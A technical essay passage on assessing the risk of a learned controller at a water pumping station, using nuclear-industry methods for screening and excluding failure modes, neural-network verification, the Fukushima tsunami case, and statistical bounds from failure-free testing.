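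Ranking by consequence alone produces a long list. In trials of an earlier scheme for pipes, almost all the equipment ranked as highly significant, which gives an operator little help in deciding where to spend money. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, has since proposed a less strict method that takes frequency into account again. Under this method, which also has ten fixed criteria, a pipe ranks high if it contributes more than one core-damage event in a million years, or if a break would lead to core damage in more than one in 100 cases. The older method set the second threshold at one in 10,000.

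NRC staff found that the first version of the new criteria would have ranked some components low even though they were above that older threshold. Many of these components were in areas prone to internal flooding. The institute then revised two of the criteria. The NRC accepts the numerical test only as a backup to the fixed criteria, and only for reactor designs whose operating experience supports the break frequencies. No learned controller has decades of recorded failures, so the older method is the better model for learned controllers.

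Its cut-off doesn't transfer directly to a learned controller, however. A single unsafe command at the pumping station has exactly a one in 10,000 chance of bursting the main, which would not exceed the cut-off. But a pipe usually breaks once and the operator repairs it, whereas a controller could repeat its error at each of 50 disturbances a year. The analyst therefore has to count the disturbances as well as estimate the chance of harm at each one.

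The 2004 text of 50.69 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. The guideline also remains in use; the NRC endorsed it in a regulatory guide in 2006 and applied it in the 2025 evaluation. Neighbouring rules may change, as the NRC has proposed a package of licensing reforms, with 17 measures by Power Magazine's count. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, one measure would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that a plant change raises risk no more than minimally. That would make the quality of a PRA's probabilities matter more.

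### Three other schemes

Layer-of-protection analysis is a simplified event tree, often used in chemical plants, that covers one accident sequence at a time. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent barrier, then compares the result with a tolerable frequency that depends on the severity of the outcome. If the result is too high, the plant needs another safety function, and the size of the gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that function must meet. For functions needed no more than once a year, the international standard IEC 61508 defines SIL 1 as a probability of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4.

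By convention, analysts assume that an ordinary control loop fails about once in ten years. The pumping station just passes with that figure, since 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.00001. But the convention is based on experience with ordinary loops. Applying it to the learned controller would mean assuming one unsafe command in 500 disturbances. The station needs this *p* of 0.002 to pass, but nobody has shown that the controller achieves it.

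If the analyst assumes that the controller always fails, the station needs another barrier that fails at most once in 500 demands. That probability, 0.002, falls in the SIL 2 band. Strictly, a barrier that had to act 50 times a year would come under a different part of the standard, which limits dangerous failures per hour.

Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering to protect infrastructure from sabotage. A team using this method assumes that skilled attackers will get into the control system, so it doesn't estimate how likely that is. The team identifies the events the organisation could not tolerate, traces how an attacker could cause them, and redesigns the plant to block those routes, preferably with physical devices that no one can reach over a network.

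This assumption is more pessimistic than *p* = 1, because an attacker can defeat several devices at once. If the station's trip relay were programmable and on the same network as the controller, an attacker might disable it before raising the pressure. A spring-loaded relief valve would then be the only barrier left, and the chance of a burst from one unsafe command would rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. Accidental controller errors don't target the relay, so the assumption is too pessimistic for them unless the two devices share a weakness.

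The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) sort uses of AI into four regions of a chart in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). One axis shows how significant a failure would be for safety or security, and the other shows how much autonomy the AI has. Neither axis shows likelihood, and the regulators do not say how to quantify the risk.

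Autonomy matters in the chart because it affects the time available to catch an error. Engineers can check the output of an AI design tool before anyone builds from it. They may have no time to check a control command, so the regulators place AI-optimised control and protection algorithms in the region of high significance and high autonomy. The pumping station's controller belongs there too. In effect the chart ranks a system by its consequences and by whether a person can act as a barrier. It leaves out relays, valves and other equipment that can also act as barriers.

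The regulators also warn about the low-significance half of their chart. An AI system that studies maintenance records for a reactor's turbine might recommend less maintenance. The turbine would then trip more often, each trip could shut down the reactor, and the safety systems would have to respond more often. A tool that issues no commands can therefore raise the frequency of the event that starts an event tree. At the pumping station, a maintenance program that doubled the number of disturbances to 100 a year would double the burst frequency for any value of *p*.

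### Harm that builds up, varies or hides in a score

Ranking by consequence works well when one error causes one accident of known size. The controller whose constant pressure swings slowly crack the pipe doesn't fit this pattern. An analyst who considers only one swing will find no consequence and drop the failure mode. She has to assume instead that the swings continue for as long as they could go unnoticed, which may be years. The failure mode then stays in the analysis, because even one cracked pipe in 50,000 years exceeds the city's limit. The earlier decision on wasteful pumping therefore holds only if the pressure stays steady.

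Small contributions can add up across modes as well. Ten failure modes that would each cause 0.000004 bursts a year, even if they always happened, would individually pass a limit of 0.00001 but together total four times that limit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that a group of components may likewise matter even when no single member does. The Electric Power Research Institute's method for pipes deals with this by tripling the failure rates of all the low-ranked pipes in the PRA at once and recalculating the total. For a learned controller, the analyst can add up the always-failed figures of the modes she means to drop and compare the sum with a small fraction of the limit.

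Harm also depends on the state of the network when the failure occurs. Suppose the city has a second main that can carry the whole supply, except on 15 days a year when crews close it for repairs. A burst floods a street whenever it happens, but during repairs it also leaves a hospital without water. With *p* = 1, and disturbances spread evenly over the year, the hospital loses water this way 0.005 × 15/365 times a year, or about once in 5,000 years. That is 20 times the limit for a burst of any kind, and a ranking based on a typical day would miss it.

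Assuming certain failure simplifies this case. A controller that always fails is equally likely to fail in every state of the network, so the analyst needs to know only how often each state coincides with a disturbance. With a realistic *p*, she also has to ask whether the controller is more likely to fail on repair days, which it may well be if the simulator rarely closed the second main during training. The Nuclear Energy Institute has analysts assess fires, earthquakes, shutdown periods and other conditions separately, because a combined result can mask the contribution of one of them. A water company could likewise rank failure modes separately for each major state of its network.

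Many companies use scores instead of frequencies. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common worksheet method, a team traditionally rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings. These ratings are only ranks. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 4, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so the product has no fixed meaning.

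When a team ranks failures by multiplying five-point scores for severity and likelihood, the order can depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose one team gives a burst main 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, a product of 5. It gives a loss of pressure 2 for severity and 4 for likelihood, a product of 8, so the loss of pressure ranks first. Another team numbers the same five severity grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The burst main now scores 16 and the loss of pressure still scores 8, so the burst main ranks first, even though both teams agree on every fact about the station.

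With a learned controller, the likelihood score may also be 1 because nobody has seen the failure yet. Multiplying by that score then pushes the worst outcomes down the list for lack of evidence. The car industry's main handbook for the method stopped multiplying the scores in 2019 and adopted a table that gives most weight to severity. Idaho National Laboratory's method adds up weighted severity scores, which has some of the same weakness as multiplying, but no guess about likelihood can outweigh them.

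### Federal risk assessments without likelihoods

US agencies have mostly left probabilities out of their assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. An executive order of October 2023 gave them 90 days to assess these risks in sectors such as water, energy and food production. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 17 assessments that nine agencies submitted. All 17 identified uses of AI, but only one gave the likelihood that a threat would lead to harm, and none measured both the size of the harm and its probability.

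The agencies blamed the deadline and a lack of data on how infrastructure companies use AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hadn't asked for likelihoods in its template either. Sixteen of the assessments listed countermeasures, but none fully matched them to particular risks, partly because the agencies hadn't worked out which risks were greater.

The agencies could have ranked the risks without knowing their likelihoods, because most of the assessments described the level of impact. They could have ordered the risks by potential harm, matched countermeasures to the worst ones first, and recorded the likelihoods as unknown. GAO is right that a full estimate of risk needs both likelihood and impact. But officials told its auditors that historical data might remain scarce, and an agency that waits for the data leaves its countermeasures unassigned. GAO did not say which findings belonged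 to which sector, so outsiders can't tell whether the descriptions of impact were precise enough to support such a ranking.

In August 2024, DHS revised its template to have agencies link countermeasures to specific uses of AI and express risks as percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. A DHS framework from that November addresses impact but not likelihood. The department agreed to close the gaps and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had required the assessments, and a wider review of infrastructure policy later paused related work. GAO still lists its recommendation as open, and as of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

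## Ruling out failure modes on the record

The pumping station's analyst has decided not to spend time on one failure mode, the wasteful but harmless running of a third pump, but she has not yet excluded it. An exclusion is a recorded decision, with stated grounds, to omit a failure mode from the risk total permanently.

Screening only decides which failure modes get detailed analysis. A mode that doesn't can still count toward the total through a crude upper bound, such as the figure obtained by assuming the controller always fails, whereas an excluded mode adds zero. Nuclear engineers often use "screened out" for both cases, which hides the difference.

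Accepting a known risk also differs from ruling out a failure mode. The city tolerates one burst main in 100,000 years and includes those bursts in the total, so a new council can see the figure and decide it is too high. The total leaves out excluded modes, so a council would have to go back to the record to reconsider one.

### Grounds that engineers accept

Most numerical criteria set a frequency below which an analyst may ignore a hazard. The American PRA standard, published by the engineering societies ASME and ANS, has such criteria for external hazards like floods and aircraft crashes. The regulator, the NRC, sets out the ones it recognises in its 2020 guide, *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*. An analyst may drop a hazard that meets the criteria in the NRC's own review plan. Otherwise, a "demonstrably conservative analysis" must show either that the hazard the designers planned for arises less than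 once in 100,000 years and would then damage the reactor core in fewer than one case in ten, or that the hazard causes core damage less than once in a million years. Both tests set the same limit on the frequency of core damage, since 0.00001 × 0.1 is 0.000001.

US rules for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada use a much lower frequency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the government's assessment "shall not include" events with "less than one chance in 100,000,000 per year". The low figure makes sense for a site that must last, because an event that happens once in 100,000 years has about a 10% chance of happening in the first 10,000 years after disposal, while an event at the repository's cut-off has a 1 in 10,000 chance. An older version of the test, which the NRC described in an earlier rulemaking, set the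 cut-off as a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years.

The same regulation excludes events between those two frequencies from the assessments of groundwater and of human intrusion, but keeps them in the main assessment of radiation doses. An exclusion therefore applies only to the assessment it was made for. At the pumping station, the analyst could exclude a failure mode from the tree for a burst main and still need it in the tree for loss of pressure.

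In the United States the cut-off also depends on how safe the plant is. In *Screening of Other External Hazards*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) explain the cut-off of one in a million years as about 1% of the highest total risk at which an operator may still use certain risk-based options. New reactor designs have far lower total risk, and the NRC asks analysts in its guide to lower the cut-off accordingly, to about one in 100 million years. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues estimate that meteorites damage a given site about six times in 100 million years, so designers of safer reactors have to study meteorite strikes, which operators of older ones may ignore.

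Fiely and colleagues work for the reactor maker Westinghouse, which would save money under a looser rule. They suggest, among other options, that analysts drop meteorite impacts large enough to devastate a continent, because a damaged reactor would add little to the harm. That is reasonable for meteorites, but it doesn't help with a learned controller, which can burst a main in a city where nothing else has gone wrong. Their complaint that the frequencies needed go "well beyond what can be established from the observational record" also applies to learned controllers, which have a much shorter record than meteorite impacts.

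The NRC may soon rely more on such cut-offs. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of reforms proposed in 2026, would define which events a reactor's design must cover, and draft guidance would sort events by how often they start. Some events that no regulation specifically addresses could then be excluded as "non-credible". The thresholds are meant to be "data-backed", which suits pipe breaks and storms. A developer with no failure data could much more easily argue that a failure is not credible than support that claim with data.

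An analyst may also exclude a failure mode because its consequences are small. The repository's assessors need not evaluate a more frequent event if leaving it out would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This is why the analyst can exclude the wasteful pumping. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, which catalogues about 68 hazards, has a similar rule for reactors. An analyst may drop a hazard that could not damage the equipment needed for a safe shutdown even at its greatest credible strength. She may also drop one that develops so slowly that staff can finish protecting the plant in time, or one that is no worse than another hazard the design already covers.

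EPRI's remaining ground is that the event is impossible, such as a tsunami at a site in the middle of a continent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* builds on the same idea. A designer "practically eliminates" an accident sequence that could cause an early or large release of radioactivity. According to the IAEA, the demonstration relies on "physical impossibility" or on "high-level confidence" that the sequence is extremely unlikely to arise. The second option requires strong evidence as well as a low probability, so an analyst's guess that *p* is tiny is not enough.

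Machine builders have a looser concept, fault exclusion, in the two-part standard ISO 13849 on the safety of control systems. DOLD's *Fault exclusion*, a glossary entry from a German relay maker, paraphrases the standard in describing it as a compromise between safety requirements and "the theoretical possibility of a fault occurring". The 2015 edition of the first part let designers exclude a fault if it was technically improbable, if general engineering experience counted against it whatever the application, or if the technical requirements of the application and its hazard justified leaving it out. Designers had to justify any exclusion in detail in the technical file. ISO (2026) has drafted a new edition of the second part, with a new clause on faults and fault exclusions. General experience is the hardest of the three grounds to use for a neural network, because engineers have no long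 shared experience of how such networks fail in plants.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but lets providers assess for themselves whether a listed system is exempt. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and give the document to the authorities on request.

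The 2024 text also required the provider to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration but keeping the written assessment. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, so a provider needs to check the current wording on this point.

A program that sets pump speeds fits none of the four descriptions, because its output takes effect directly. A tool that sorts maintenance reports might fit one. That would exempt the tool from legal duties, but bad maintenance advice can still raise the risk at a plant, so the analyst should keep the tool in her assessment.

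### A governor, a proof and a clean test log

Suppose the station's pumps can break apart above 1,800 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the controller can command up to 2,400 rpm. Each pump shaft has a mechanical governor, whose spinning weights move outwards as the speed rises and release a clutch at 1,650 rpm. This keeps the pump below the speed that would destroy it, whatever the controller commands. The analyst can therefore rule out pump damage caused by overspeed commands without knowing anything about the neural network. The exclusion still holds if the network is retrained, but only until somebody changes the governor.

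The exclusion is also narrow. A pump at 1,600 rpm can still push the pressure past the limit when the city is using little water, so the fault tree for a burst main still includes event *G*, in which the controller raises the speed when the pressure is already high.

A clutch can seize, too. If it did so on one demand in 1,000, and the controller called for overspeed at each of the 50 disturbances a year, a pump would run too fast about once in 20 years. The analyst can include the seized clutch in a fault tree for a wrecked pump, or she can argue for a fault exclusion on the clutch if the same design has a long record elsewhere and the station tests it regularly. An exclusion would be easier to justify for a limit with no moving parts, such as a motor too weak to drive the pump past 1,650 rpm under any load.

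No device at the station physically prevents *G*, but a formal proof might rule it out. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Neural-network verification produces these proofs, commonly by passing whole ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values.

A toy network with two neurons shows the steps. Its input is the pressure reading in bar. The first neuron outputs how far the reading exceeds 5, and the second outputs how far it exceeds 5.5. Each outputs zero if the reading is below its threshold. The command, a change in pump speed, is the second output minus the first. The analyst wants to prove that the controller never raises the speed when the reading is between 5.5 and 6.5 bar.

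Over that range, the first number lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. The largest second number minus the smallest first one is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which would be an increase, so the attempt fails. But no single reading produces both of those values. The verifier splits the range at 6 bar and tries each half:

5.5 to 6 bar: command ≤ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

6 to 6.5 bar: command ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

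The command can't be positive in either half, which proves the claim. The actual command is −0.5 throughout the range, so the bounds were still loose, but they were tight enough for the proof.

Bigger networks can need an enormous number of splits. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying networks of this common type is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. They still proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Its benchmarks have ranged from those aircraft networks to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though at that size the tools check only small changes to individual pictures.

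A pump controller with a dozen sensor readings and a few hundred neurons is near the small end of this scale, so a proof about *G* is a realistic aim in 2026. A successful proof would let the analyst remove *G* from the fault tree. With *L* (the false low reading) included, the tree has five controller events and 20 minimal cut sets. Removing *G* would leave 16 cut sets.

*L* would stay because the proof is about readings. If a blocked sensor reads too low and the network raises the speed in response, it violates nothing the analyst has proved. *T*, a speed reduction that comes too late, would also stay because the proof concerns one command at a time, while *T* depends on how the pressure changes over several minutes. Ruling out *T* would require a proof that includes a mathematical model of the pumps and pipes as well as the network. Tools for such combined proofs exist, but their published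 examples mostly involve simple plants and short time spans, partly because the bounds can get looser at each step. The result also depends on the accuracy of the plant model. An engineer also has to check that the plant's computer rounds numbers in a way the verifier allows for.

A proof also does not correct a poor requirement. The policy whose pressure swings slowly crack the pipe would still provably keep the pressure between 4 and 6 bar.

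The third possible ground, that nobody has ever seen the failure in testing, is much weaker than the other two. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the British regulator, gives two examples of defects that even robust testing misses because they lie between test cases. An untested valve of a familiar design will probably behave like the tested ones, but a network can respond very differently to an untested input than to similar inputs.

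Failures in rare situations are even harder to rule out from the operating record. In the station's operating profile, hydrants open while a pump is out about once a year, and the controller mishandles an assumed 5% of these cases. Ten years of service would include about ten such cases, and the chance that the controller handles all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The log would therefore more likely than not show no failures in the situation that contributes most to *p*.

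Fiely and colleagues treat a similar lack of recorded events more carefully. Four centuries of sunspot records show no sign of a solar flare above a certain size, but the researchers still assign such flares a frequency of 0.5/400, or one in 800 years. A log with no instance of a failure mode can likewise support an upper bound on its probability, and the failure mode then stays in the total with that bound.

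### What the record contains

An exclusion is only as useful as its written justification. EPRI calls this justification a "sometimes overlooked output" of screening and asks analysts to record the team, data sources, criteria and decisions. The Yucca Mountain rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a technical basis for either inclusion or exclusion. Requiring both is useful because an analyst who has to justify only exclusions has a reason to keep trivial failure modes, which obscure the important ones.

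A learned controller needs a few more entries than a flood or a storm. The two exclusions at the station might read as follows.

| Entry | Overspeed | Wrong increase |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Command above 1,800 rpm wrecks a pump | *G*: controller raises speed at a reading of 5.5 to 6.5 bar |
| Ground | Physical limit | Formal proof |
| Evidence | Drawings of the governor, yearly speed test | Output of the verifier, with the exact claim it proved |
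| Assumptions | Clutch releases at 1,650 rpm; pump withstands 1,800 | Readings are correct; plant computer rounds as the verifier allows |
| Software version | Any | One file of weights, with its checksum |
| Owner | Head of maintenance | Head of control engineering |
| Events that reopen it | New governor, clutch or pump; failed speed test | Retraining; rescaled sensor; reading above 6.5 bar |

The software version matters most for the proof because the proof covers only the weights that were verified. After any retraining, the engineers have to run the verifier again before they rely on the exclusion. If the controller kept learning during operation, the proof would lapse at the next weight update, perhaps within minutes, though the governor would still cap the speed.

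The owner of an exclusion has to notice when an event reopens it. At many plants, the people who replace clutches don't read risk assessments, and the people who retrain networks may never visit the pump hall. If the record names an analyst who left two years ago, nobody will notice that a new clutch reopens the exclusion.

Someone also has to check that the record matches the plant. The NRC expects analysts to walk around the site to confirm the basis for dropping a hazard. An engineer can inspect the governor in the same way. For the network, she can compare the checksum of the weights on the plant's computer with the one in the record, which takes a few seconds and would catch an unreported update.

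### Two hundred small exclusions

Suppose the analyst copies the 1% rule from the reactor industry. The city tolerates 0.00001 bursts a year, so she excludes any failure mode that contributes less than 0.0000001, or one burst in ten million years. Two hundred modes turn out to lie just under this line, and she excludes them all. Their sum is

200 × 0.0000001 = 0.00002 bursts a year,

or 2 in 100,000 years. That is twice the city's limit, and her reported total contains none of it.

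The controller's error probability gives the same result. With two barriers behind it, an unsafe command bursts the main once in 10,000 times, so one burst in ten million years corresponds to one unsafe command in 50,000 disturbances. Two hundred such modes give a *p* of 200/50,000, or 0.004, which is twice the station's limit of 0.002. This calculation doesn't assume independent modes. If some of them overlap, the true total is smaller than the sum, but the analyst can't rely on a smaller total unless she knows how much they overlap.

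Fiely and colleagues sort meteorites into 17 size classes. In all but one, the estimated frequency of damage to a site is below the cut-off of one in 100 million years, so an analyst who tested each class separately could drop 16 of the 17. The combined frequency for those 16 is about 3.5 in 100 million years, more than three times the cut-off. Fiely and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the sum over all the classes with the cut-off.

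Analysts choose how broadly to define a failure mode, just as they chose the size of each class. A mode that causes one burst in a million years fails the station's test. If the analyst splits it by time of day and tank level into 20 modes of equal frequency, each causes one burst in 20 million years and passes. She may have a good reason to split it, since finer categories describe the controller's behaviour better. But a cut-off per mode means little unless the record also limits how finely she may divide the modes.

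One remedy comes from the analysis of reactor fires. When analysts skip the detailed study of a plant area because its calculated contribution to risk is small, the NRC has them add that contribution back into the total at the end, so that the risk is not treated as zero. Analysts assign no figure to areas they drop on qualitative grounds, since the contribution of those areas should be negligible.

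Another remedy is to set one risk budget for all exclusions together. If that budget were a tenth of the city's limit, the 200 modes could contribute at most 0.000001 bursts a year in total, an average of 0.000000005 each. With the existing barriers, that average allows each mode one unsafe command in a million disturbances, or about one in 20,000 years of service. No test log will support such a low figure. The analyst would have to find physical limits or proofs for most of the modes and include the rest in the total at their upper bounds.

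### Tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station in Japan opened in 1971 with protection against a tsunami of 3.1 metres, a figure based on waves recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. In 2002 the operator, TEPCO, recalculated the figure with a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and got 5.7 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres, so it seemed impossible for a tsunami to flood the buildings.

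That exclusion of a higher wave was largely a by-product of the method, which took its earthquakes from the historical record. The record contained great tsunami earthquakes further north and south along the Japan Trench, but none off the coast of Fukushima.

In July 2002 a government earthquake panel disagreed, concluding that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled a known earthquake from farther north as if it had happened off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. That July, managers decided to ask the civil engineers' society for further study and left the defences unchanged. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake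 caused a tsunami that flooded the site to around 15 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 lost all AC power, and three of them melted down.

A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 a year. That is 200 times the cut-off in the American test, below which an analyst may consider dropping a hazard. The comparison is rough, since Japan did not use that test and not every such earthquake would send a 15-metre wave to this site. But even if only one in 100 did, such a wave would come about once in 50,000 years, which is still more frequent than the cut-off.

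The panel had rated its confidence in the forecast as fairly low, and this weighed heavily in court. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts had found that they could not have reliably foreseen such a wave. Reopening a decision to exclude a failure mode should require a much less certain forecast than convicting someone does.

At Fukushima, a 9-metre wave would have damaged the seawater pumps by the shore and left the reactor buildings dry, but a wave a few metres higher could flood electrical equipment for several reactors at once. EPRI, which counts Fukushima among the reasons for robust screening, tells analysts to use a lower cut-off near such a cliff edge, where a slightly stronger hazard does far more damage. It also lists events that should prompt them to revisit an earlier decision, including new data about a hazard's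 frequency or strength. If TEPCO had recorded "any official forecast or internal calculation above 10 metres" as a reopening event, the 2008 calculation would have reopened the decision almost three years before the tsunami. TEPCO might not have finished a sea wall in that time, but it probably could have installed watertight doors and a generator on higher ground.

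## What tests without a failure can show

Tests without a failure set a tighter upper limit on the probability of failure when there are more of them and when they more closely resemble real service.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the pumping station's controller has handled *n* disturbances without an unsafe command. If every disturbance carries the same error probability *p*, and no outcome affects another, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the 95% upper limit:

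(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. For 100 clean tests, the full formula gives 0.0295 and the shortcut gives 0.03.

With the relay and the relief valve in place, *p* must be at most 0.002. Showing this takes 3/0.002 = 1,500 clean disturbances, or 30 years of service at 50 a year. Without them, *p* would have to be at most 2 in ten million, and showing that would take 15 million clean disturbances, or 300,000 years.

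Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a paper on self-driving cars, that if the true failure rate *p* were above the 95% limit, a run without failures would have had at most a 5% chance. People often misread the 95% as the probability that *p* lies below the limit. To get such a probability, an assessor would have to say which values of *p* she found plausible before the tests. The limit is also higher than a best guess would be. The frequency of 0.5/400 a year that Fiely and colleagues gave to unseen solar flares is closer to a best guess, and the 95% limit from 400 years without such a flare would be six times higher.

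A controller can also meet the requirement and still be likely to fail the test. With the failure region assumed earlier, the station's controller has a *p* of 0.0015, which meets the requirement, but its chance of handling 1,500 disturbances without an error is only about 11%. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a *p* of about 0.00007, nearly 30 times lower than the city requires. The engineers could plan from the start to allow one error, but they would then need about 2,370 disturbances, or 47 years.

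### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two 1993 papers turned this arithmetic into a general argument: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London. The papers differ in detail but share most of their premises.

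Some systems must fail so rarely that no operator expects to see a failure. For aircraft, the usual figure is one failure in a billion flight hours, which *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) still cites as a threshold for large-scale use.

Showing this by running the software would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who had no strong opinion about a program beforehand, and who has watched it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, can give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

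Extrapolating from a debugging record is an unreliable way to predict a program's final failure rate, even if failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. The frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A curve fitted to the record would have to extend far beyond the data, and the last repair might have added a new fault. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims for self-driving cars that extrapolate the falling number of takeovers by human drivers.

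Redundancy could also make a very low failure rate easier to show, but only if the programs are known to fail independently. Their failure rates could then be multiplied, so two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a careful development process, good results from similar products, or a partial proof. Littlewood and Strigini accept that each kind can raise an assessor's confidence, but they say nobody knows how to derive a figure like one in a billion, even from all of them together. If this whole argument is right, nobody can show before a system enters service that it meets such a requirement.

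The requirement itself is the easiest premise to give up. The argument applies in full to a pumping station without barriers, but only weakly to a *p* of 0.002, which is demanding but achievable for a patient operator. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by arranging the plant so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. For conventional software, the premise about indirect evidence is the most open to dispute, since engineers can inspect a short program line by line. For learned controllers, that premise is stronger than it was in 1993. Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes assurance depend more on test results.

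### Starting from a few stated beliefs

Bayesian inference lets an assessor formally combine indirect evidence with test results. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p* that expresses what she believed before the tests, and updates it with the results. When the tests produce no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior. Few engineers could defend a complete prior distribution, so many choose one for mathematical convenience.

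Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer assumptions than choosing a single prior. The assessor states only the beliefs she can support, considers every prior that is consistent with them, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. Suppose the designers aimed for an error probability of at most *ε*, and the assessor has confidence *θ* that they achieved it. She makes no claim about what happens if they didn't. After *n* clean tests, her probability that *p* is within some looser bound *b* is at least

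*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior has two points. It places all of *θ* at *ε*, the worst value that her stated belief allows, and the remaining probability just above *b*, where the controller breaks the requirement by so little that tests without a failure hardly count against it.

At the station, *b* is 0.002. Suppose the designers aimed for a controller ten times better, with an *ε* of 0.0002. The number of disturbances without a failure that the assessor needs to reach 95% confidence then depends on her starting confidence.

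| Confidence before testing that *p* ≤ 0.0002 | Clean disturbances needed | Years of service |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,850 | 57 |
| 50% | 1,630 | 33 |
| 90% | 415 | 8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor with good grounds for being 90% sure saves more than 20 years of testing compared with the 3/*n* rule, though "95%" means different things in the two calculations. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests at all, so a reviewer should examine the basis for *θ* most closely. No number of failure-free tests can support a bound tighter than *ε*, because the assessor has said nothing about values below it.

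The 1993 conclusion still holds under the same formula. Without barriers, *b* is 2 in ten million. Even if the designer aimed for a tenth of that and an assessor were 90% confident that the design achieved it, the test would still need about 4.2 million disturbances without a failure, which would take 83,000 years. Prior confidence of this kind reduces the testing to a little over a quarter of what would otherwise be needed, but the station would need to reduce it by a factor of thousands.

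Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to self-driving cars, whose core software is learned. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, used the conventional method and found that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. Under the theorem, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the conventional method requires.

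The 90% would have to come mainly from parts that are not learned, such as a simple system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. An assessor at the pumping station can't use this argument for *p*, because the event tree already includes the station's equivalents of that system, the relay and the relief valve. Using them again to justify a high *θ* would count their protection twice.

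The least favourable prior changes with the question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how likely a program is to handle its next 46 demands, which is close to a year's disturbances at the station. Under the commonly used uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance of success. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of *p*: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that matches those probabilities, reaching 99% takes 46,861 clean demands. The tenfold gap comes from the exact shape of the uniform prior, and an assessor seldom has evidence for that shape.

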